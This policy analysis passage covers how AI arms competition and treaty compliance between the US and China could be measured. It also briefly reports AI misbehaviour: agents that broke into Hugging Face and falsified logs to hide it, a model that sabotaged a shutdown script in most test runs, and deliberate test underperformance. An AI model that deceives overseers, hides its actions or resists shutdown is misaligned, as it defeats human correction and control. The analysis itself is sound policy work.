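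Frontier models could also affect war without being part of any weapon. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI that speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old rate, and submarines that a navy had planned to use for decades might no longer be able to hide. An analyst looking only for AI in fielded systems would notice the better sonar but not the AI-accelerated research behind it. For this kind of danger, compute and model scores would be more informative than procurement records, even though they are of little use for assessing drones.

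### Official comparisons of adoption

Governments could fill some of these gaps with secret intelligence, and the United States has said that it will. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly update joint assessments of how far the national security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries had adopted AI. Both were to adjust their own adoption efforts in response. Lamberth and Scharre had recommended something close to this, although the plan's purpose is to keep ahead of rivals, not to negotiate with them.

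The wording implies that such assessments already existed, but the government has not published one. Four months before the Action Plan appeared, the defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to close its Office of Net Assessment, which had compared American and foreign military strength since 1973, and asked for a plan to rebuild it in a new form. The Action Plan also called for public evaluations of Chinese models, and CAISI has produced several. The public can therefore follow the gap between American and Chinese models much better than the gap between the two countries' armed forces.

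Secrecy is understandable, because an honest comparison would list American weaknesses and might expose the sources behind the Chinese figures, but it also hinders arms control. During the missile gap, the Air Force and its critics could at least argue about a number of launchers, and satellites eventually settled the question. An adoption score that combined spending, training, data and battlefield results could not be checked this way, so each agency could defend the weights that suited it. The assessors could reduce this problem by reporting separately how many units have a given tool, how often they use it, how many people can maintain it, and how long it took to arrive.

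### Limiting what inspectors can see

Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting a weapon's physical features, which would spare inspectors from examining its software. States have used physical thresholds in arms agreements before. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, they renounced explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams, which covered exploding rifle bullets but not artillery shells. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe defined a battle tank partly by an unladen weight of at least 16.5 tonnes and a gun of at least 75 millimetres, both of which anyone could check with a scale and a ruler.

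Suppose an agreement banned armed drones lighter than 25 kilograms. Weight is easy to measure, but soldiers can turn a camera drone into an armed one in minutes by strapping a grenade to it. Negotiators could extend the ban to unarmed drones, but that would also restrict farmers, surveyors and film crews.

Counting would be just as difficult. Ukraine's government planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. Even inspectors who accounted for 99 percent of them would miss 45,000. If each drone takes up 20 litres when packed, 100,000 fit into about 30 twelve-metre shipping containers, which no satellite could distinguish from other containers. Observation can therefore help in judging whether someone has used small armed drones, because they are recognizable on sight, but not in counting stockpiles.

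Limits on physical features suit large machines better than small ones. Uncrewed combat aircraft need runways or launchers, uncrewed warships need harbours, and factories build no more than hundreds of each. A cap on their number, or on how many missiles each can carry, would work much like older limits on bombers and ships. It would not cover the cheap, numerous weapons that worry many campaigners most.

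It may also be too late to ban small drones. When Lamberth and Scharre wrote in 2022, cheap attack drones were a minor part of most arsenals. By early 2025, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment in Ukraine. Few states would now give up such an effective weapon, even if it were easy to define. The 1868 ban on explosive projectiles under 400 grams ran into the same problem. Once aircraft appeared, their crews wanted small explosive shells to fire at other aircraft, and within a few decades air forces were using shells well below the limit.

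## Reading the indicators together

Before armed forces can use a large AI model, someone has to make and buy the chips, install them in a building with enough power and cooling, and train the model. Each step leaves different evidence. The table lists the main kinds of evidence in roughly that order, with approximate delays. The last column shows what a planner can use each kind for: early warning, deciding whether to negotiate, or verifying an agreement.

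| Evidence | What it measures | Typical delay | Main error | Ease of gaming | Useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and trade records | Compute a country could use | One to several months | Smuggled and rented chips | Moderate, through intermediaries | Warning, negotiation; verifying limits far from the current estimate |
| Satellite images, permits, power use | Place and size of large sites | Days to weeks; construction shows a year or more ahead | Unknown chip type, missed small sites | Hard above about 10 MW, easy below | Warning; verifying high limits |
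| Training-compute estimates | Computation behind one model | Weeks after release, or never | Undisclosed model size and data | Easy without access to the developer's records | Negotiation; verification only with access |
| Model tests | Abilities of an available model | Weeks after release; often never for internal models | Saturated tests, cheating | Easy to fail on purpose, harder to fake success | Warning, negotiation |
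| Lags between models | Speed of spread | Unknown until a follower catches up | Choice of test and dates | Moderate | Negotiation |
| Budgets and procurement | What forces plan to buy | Months to years | Secret contracts, broad keywords | Easy, by not publishing | Warning, negotiation |
| Wreckage, leaks, attack reports | What forces use | Days to years | Unrepresentative cases | Hard for hardware, easy for software | Judging military value; occasionally proving a breach |

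The earliest evidence reveals the least about military use. Freshly cleared land can give a year's warning of a data centre but doesn't show how the owner will use the computers. Wreckage can show how a weapon worked, but only after someone has fired it. Without help from the observed state, only the top two rows are much use for verification, and only for limits that allow a wide margin of error.

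### A wide compute gap beside a short lag

Some of these indicators seem to contradict each other. American companies own about five times as much compute as Chinese companies can use, though the ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 8.5. Yet the best Chinese open models are only about four to seven months behind American ones on most tests.

People can reach opposite conclusions by choosing different indicators. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Two months earlier, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, had claimed that the gap between the two countries' best models had basically disappeared, citing a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 percent, on a leaderboard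 where users vote for the better of two answers. The percentage means very little, because adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut it to 1.6 percent without changing how often each one wins. It is more useful to know that a 39-point lead means the American model would win about 55 percent of the votes.

Bessent was talking about chips and Huxiu about models, so both could be partly right. A rough calculation shows how a large compute gap can produce a short lag. Suppose the leader has *R* times the follower's compute, and both devote the same share to their best model. If the compute behind the largest models grows *h*-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency *g*-fold, the follower matches the leader's present model after *L* years, where

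$$(gh)^{L}=R,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L=\frac{\ln R}{\ln (gh)}.$$

With *R* at 5.1 and *h* at 5, the lag is 7.2 months if efficiency rises threefold a year and 4.5 months if it rises 16-fold. These figures are close to the measured lags. The match may be partly luck, because the formula assumes equally good methods on both sides and ignores copying. Still, the calculation shows that a fivefold compute gap is compatible with a six-month lag in a field growing this fast.

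A planner could also use the formula to spot implausibly short lags. If the lag fell to one month while the compute gap stayed fivefold, compute and methods together would have to improve about 300 million-fold a year to account for the change. Copying, theft, hidden chips or leaked test questions would all be more plausible explanations.

On November 16 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. If this removed all of China's rented compute, about a third of its estimated total, the American advantage would rise from 5.1 to 7.7 times. The formula would then predict a lag one to two months longer. That increase is smaller than the spread among the published lags, so a planner probably couldn't detect the change for some time.

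Company statements may show it sooner. Alibaba and Tencent have told investors that Chinese laboratories will need to rely more on domestic chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Greater reliance on domestic chips would also make the disputed estimates of Huawei's output more important. Bessent says that China has ordered few of the H200 chips it may legally buy, but sales figures alone can't show whether this is because domestic chips are good enough, smugglers supply better ones, or Beijing has discouraged purchases.

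### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a hidden data centre. A search would detect such a site 80 percent of the time, and would raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time if there were none. If the search raises an alarm, the probability of a site is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.05}=\frac{0.080}{0.125}=64\%.$$

If the search finds nothing, the probability is

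$$\frac{0.1\times0.2}{0.1\times0.2+0.9\times0.95}=\frac{0.020}{0.875}=2.3\%.$$

Even with this fairly good search, more than a third of alarms would therefore be false. An alarm would justify an inspection but not ending a treaty.

The result also depends heavily on the initial estimate. An official who put the chance of a hidden site at 1 percent would raise it to only 14 percent after the alarm, while one who started at 30 percent would raise it to 87 percent. The two officials could agree on every technical detail of the search and still disagree about whether to accuse the other country. Similarly, during the missile gap, the Air Force and the Army drew different conclusions from the same failure to find launchers.

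A second alarm helps a lot if it comes from an independent source. If another search with the same error rates also finds a site, the probability rises from 64 to 97 percent. But if the second analyst repeats the first one's conclusion half the time, perhaps because both use the same list of suspect buildings, the second alarm raises the probability to only 75 percent. If the analyst always repeats the first conclusion, the probability stays at 64 percent.

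Finding nothing is also less reassuring when indicators share sources. Two independent searches that found nothing would lower the chance of a hidden site to 0.5 percent. If half the time the second search only repeated the first, the chance would be 1.4 percent.

Multiple reports of a claim corroborate it only if they draw on separate evidence. In November 2026 AsiaOne, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* all reported an understanding between the US and Chinese presidents about military AI. All three relied on one television interview with Bessent, so they count as a single source. Estimates of chip smuggling have the same problem. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a congressional hearing that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips. His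 testimony is evidence that smuggling happens, but not of how many chips are involved, and he may have been relying partly on the same cases as outside analysts.

Before counting how many sources agree, a planner should ask what could make them all wrong at once. A satellite search and a whistleblower are likely to fail for different reasons, but two satellite searches that look for the same kind of cooling tower would both miss a building without one.

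### Layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a system meant to provide this kind of independence. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. For declared work, the tasks are to confirm that models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and to check that models, data and code have the required properties. The other two are to account for all computation at known data centres, and to make sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

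They then describe six "layers", each of which could in principle do all four tasks if states built it fully:

- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do;
- network taps that copy data passing between chips;
- sensors, such as power meters, that help check whether declared work adds up to the total;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

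Satellite images and open-source information are only supplements in this system.

Suppose each of the six layers independently had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm. Then 98 percent of violations would trigger at least one alarm, but if the parties acted on every alarm, they would wrongly accuse a compliant state 26 percent of the time. If they waited until at least two layers raised an alarm, they would still catch 89 percent of violations, and false accusations would fall to 3 percent. With several mediocre but independent layers, the parties can ignore a single alarm and still catch most violations, which they couldn't do with only one layer.

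The paper calls its layers "largely independent", which is more plausible for some than for others. A flaw in a chip's design need not affect whistleblowing. But whistleblowing, interviews and some kinds of intelligence all depend on people who know about the violation, so a state could weaken all three by restricting a secret project to a few loyal engineers.

Layers that miss the same projects could catch far fewer violations together than independent layers would. Three independent layers that each had a 50 percent chance of success would together catch 88 percent of violations. If instead 40 percent of secret projects were too closed for any of the three to penetrate, and each layer independently caught five-sixths of the rest, each would still catch half of all violations, but together they would catch only 60 percent.

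Only the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. Network taps and power meters record only what happens where someone has installed them, so hidden sites would remain the hardest problem. The scheme covers uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, which leaves out most drones. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that proving a state kept a technical rule doesn't show that the rule made anyone safer.

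### A cap on large training runs

A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP would be easier to verify with the available indicators than most military limits. Inspectors could compare each country's chip purchases with the chips at its declared sites, then search for any that are missing.

Public estimates of that difference are much too rough to rule out a prohibited run. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The gap of 1.31 million would be enough to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 22 days at 40 percent utilization.

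Other evidence can make up for some of the error. At one kilowatt each, 1.31 million H100-equivalents would use about 1.3 gigawatts, so a single site holding them all would be among the largest data centres anyone has found. Splitting them into 10 MW sites, around the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable, would take about 130 buildings. Even if monitors had an independent 2 percent chance of noticing each building, they would have a 93 percent chance of noticing at least one. Diverting chips that already serve ordinary customers would be harder to notice, because it could happen at a known site. To prevent that, inspectors would need the records of computation that Baker and colleagues propose.

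Model tests could provide another warning. A country might release a model far better than its declared training compute could explain. The cause might be an undeclared training run, but it could also be distillation or a better algorithm, both of which the agreement might allow. The result would therefore justify questions and perhaps an inspection.

Baker and colleagues point out that the parties could define a state's refusal of the inspection as a violation in itself, or presume that it indicates one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Inspectors would then not have to prove that a secret run took place. However, a state might also refuse to protect unrelated secrets.

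### A rule on military use

A rule that humans must make certain military decisions would be far harder for outsiders to verify. The United States and China may already have agreed to one. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.

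Neither government has published the understanding in writing, according to VOA. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi appealed more generally for AI to remain under human control. As TechRadar observes, the two governments haven't publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they would still have to decide which actions are "major" and how much human involvement is enough. In 2024, they made a similar but narrower commitment about decisions to use nuclear weapons.

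Most of the indicators in the table don't help a planner judge whether a rival lets software approve major strikes. A planner who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of this should keep that estimate after counting the rival's chips, because the count would be the same either way. A satellite image of a command post would also look the same.

Even a full account of the decision might not settle whether a state had complied. According to CNN, as relayed by Huxiu, American special operations analysts used a chatbot in spring 2026 to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. Its output wrongly indicated that the ship was taking nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and the boarding operation was under way when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. If CNN's story is right, humans were involved throughout, so the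 operation would have satisfied a simple rule requiring human involvement even if nobody had reread the report.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions must remain human. The two governments could list the actions that need human approval, such as launching a missile at another state's territory, and require a named officer to review the underlying evidence before approving each one. They could also keep tamper-resistant records of who approved what and how long each approval took. Neither would want to show those records to a rival during a war, but the records might help investigators afterwards. For now, such a rule depends mostly on each side's own interest in keeping control of its forces, and a leak is the most likely way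 a violation would be exposed.

### A channel for reporting incidents

An agreement to report dangerous incidents requires much less verification because it doesn't limit what either side can build or use. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that American officials proposed an alert system in September 2026 for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent discussed it with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. China's commerce ministry counts that round of trade talks as the first dialogue on AI, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

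The governments confirmed the arrangement during Xi's state visit later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November.

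UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that both governments had set the November session for November 27, but whether it took place is unconfirmed. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, separately from the working session Bessent had described on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

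The governments also haven't said publicly what counts as an incident. Experts interviewed by VOA gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to systems in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks. A government would probably be more willing to report an accident than an attack it had ordered.

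The definition also affects how many messages the channel carries. Huxiu cites a British organization that recorded 306 cases of AI acting out of control in July 2026. If governments reported every such case, they would exchange about ten messages a day, and officials might start to ignore them. A threshold limited to serious threats to national security would produce far fewer messages, but Huxiu says that what counts as serious is unsettled and that China doesn't want one side to set the threshold alone.

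Governments can report only the incidents they know about. Triolo thinks each would first need a domestic system that required large AI companies to report serious incidents. In VOA's example, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from July 11 to 13, and the company discovered on July 20 that its agents had probably been responsible. Even an honest government with a working channel might therefore have sent its warning a week late.

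A lack of reports through the channel could mean that nothing had happened, that nobody had noticed, or that a government had decided not to tell. A useful measure would be the share of publicly known serious incidents that had been reported through the channel before they became public. It would still miss successful cover-ups, but a low share would show that the channel wasn't working.

The governments also need to decide who will answer an alert. They haven't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent and He are economic officials, but an incident like the one with the cargo ship would need an immediate call between armed forces. The two countries have separate military talks. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on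 November 2 and 3, and another met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

Lonergan calls the September arrangements confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She does not consider them arms control because they have no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power. She wrote before the November understanding on military decisions, which would limit how the two countries use AI. If that understanding exists as Bessent described it, it is closer to arms control, although nobody can yet check it.

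### The case against AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue that better metrics and definitions would not solve the underlying problem, which is that states compete over AI because their political goals conflict. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They think China would therefore join an agreement only if it expected to gain an advantage. China is behind in leading models and in the hardware to run them, so a general slowdown would give it time to catch up, particularly if it cheated.

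They also think cheating would be one-sided. American companies would mostly obey a treaty because the law would require it, while the Chinese Communist Party could make sure Chinese companies did not. Better detection might not help if other countries lack the will to respond, as they did when they knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles. Dodge and Hochberg add that arms treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered, while a dishonest adversary that ignored the rules learned more. Cooperation can also spread the technology it is meant to control. Some of the expertise shared under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme ended up in weapons programmes.

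Their technical objection is that AI is a general-purpose capability that inspectors can't count the way they count missiles. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They say that chip-hours, model weights, talent and electricity are not suited to inspections or ceilings. They instead want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise while developing AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that these advantages could last five to ten years.

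Many of these points are sound. No metric can give governments the will to respond to a violation, and a common ceiling would require the leader to give up more than the follower. The legal brief and the phishing campaign illustrate why outsiders can't verify most rules about use.

The claim that compute can't be inspected is weaker. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity for weeks, so inspectors could detect it even if they couldn't tell whether a model was writing a brief or a phishing message. Dodge and Hochberg offer no evidence that inspectors couldn't count chips. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it makes the missing evidence more noticeable.

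Their own policy also depends on tracking chips. To deny China advanced hardware, the United States has to know who buys it, where it goes and who rents it, which is much of what a treaty inspector would need to know. They cite smuggling and cloud rentals as signs that a treaty would leak, but both would weaken export controls too. Export controls do have the advantage that they need no Chinese consent and can tolerate some leakage. A high cap on training could also tolerate some leakage, but a total ban could not.

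Because China is behind, states could agree on a ratio, as the naval powers did in 1922, instead of a common ceiling. China might well reject a ratio that kept it permanently behind. That would make an agreement harder to negotiate, but it doesn't show that every possible agreement would harm the United States.

Racing ahead is also a poor answer to accidents. Dodge and Hochberg cite an experiment in which an OpenAI model, without an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Denying chips to China would not stop an American model from behaving this way outside a test. Baker and colleagues argue that severe shared risks can motivate even rivals to cooperate, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Such risks are a reason to report incidents even if Dodge and Hochberg are right about limits, because neither country would have to slow down to maintain a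 warning channel.

### Who should keep the record

Governments have the best access to information but can share the least of it. Intelligence agencies can collect information that private analysts can't, but publishing it could reveal how they got it. Regulators can make companies at home disclose chip sales or training compute, usually in confidence. American law, for instance, keeps information in export licence applications confidential unless the government decides that releasing it is in the national interest. A government would also be judging itself as well as its rival, and might choose methods that favoured its own position.

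Public institutes such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have the staff to run difficult tests, and companies sometimes give them models before release. The institutes can legally test any open-weight model, but they need a foreign developer's permission to examine its unreleased models.

A UN body might be more acceptable to states outside the rivalry, but it could see only what its members allowed. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants under agreements with states, and no UN body has similar rights over data centres. The scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025 covers only non-military matters. Politics can also interrupt reporting. China stopped reporting to the UN's voluntary register of conventional arms transfers in the late 1990s because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan there, and China did not resume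 for about a decade.

Private trackers are quicker and more open about their methods. Epoch AI publishes its estimates and corrections, so critics can find mistakes that might have remained in a secret assessment. However, it can use only public and commercial sources and can't compel anyone to answer questions. Sharing information with it is also riskier in China than in the United States. American permits for backup generators are often online, while China's counter-espionage law, which the government broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security. A Chinese researcher who sent a similar permit to a foreign tracker could be in serious trouble.

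No single organization tracking these indicators is likely to be both well informed and widely trusted. A practical arrangement would be for private trackers and institutes to publish estimates, and for governments to compare them confidentially with secret information. If the American and Chinese governments used the same public methods, their officials could at least learn whether they disagreed about the number of chips or about their significance. Seismologists made progress on nuclear tests in a similar way, once the Americans and Soviets could calibrate their instruments at each other's test sites.

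Publication can still make competition worse. A report that China is four months behind may persuade American officials to hurry and convince Chinese officials that they can win. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said on a panel there that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. But secrecy can also intensify a race, as the missile gap showed.

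The effect therefore depends on what the record contains. Publishing national chip totals, with honest error ranges, could correct exaggerated fears without helping anyone build a better model. Publishing instructions for a successful cyberattack would help attackers, even if the purpose was to measure capability. The effect of publishing lags is harder to judge, because a short lag can alarm the leader even when the estimate is accurate. Trackers could make misreading less likely by publishing the compute gap beside the lag and naming the tests used to estimate the lag.
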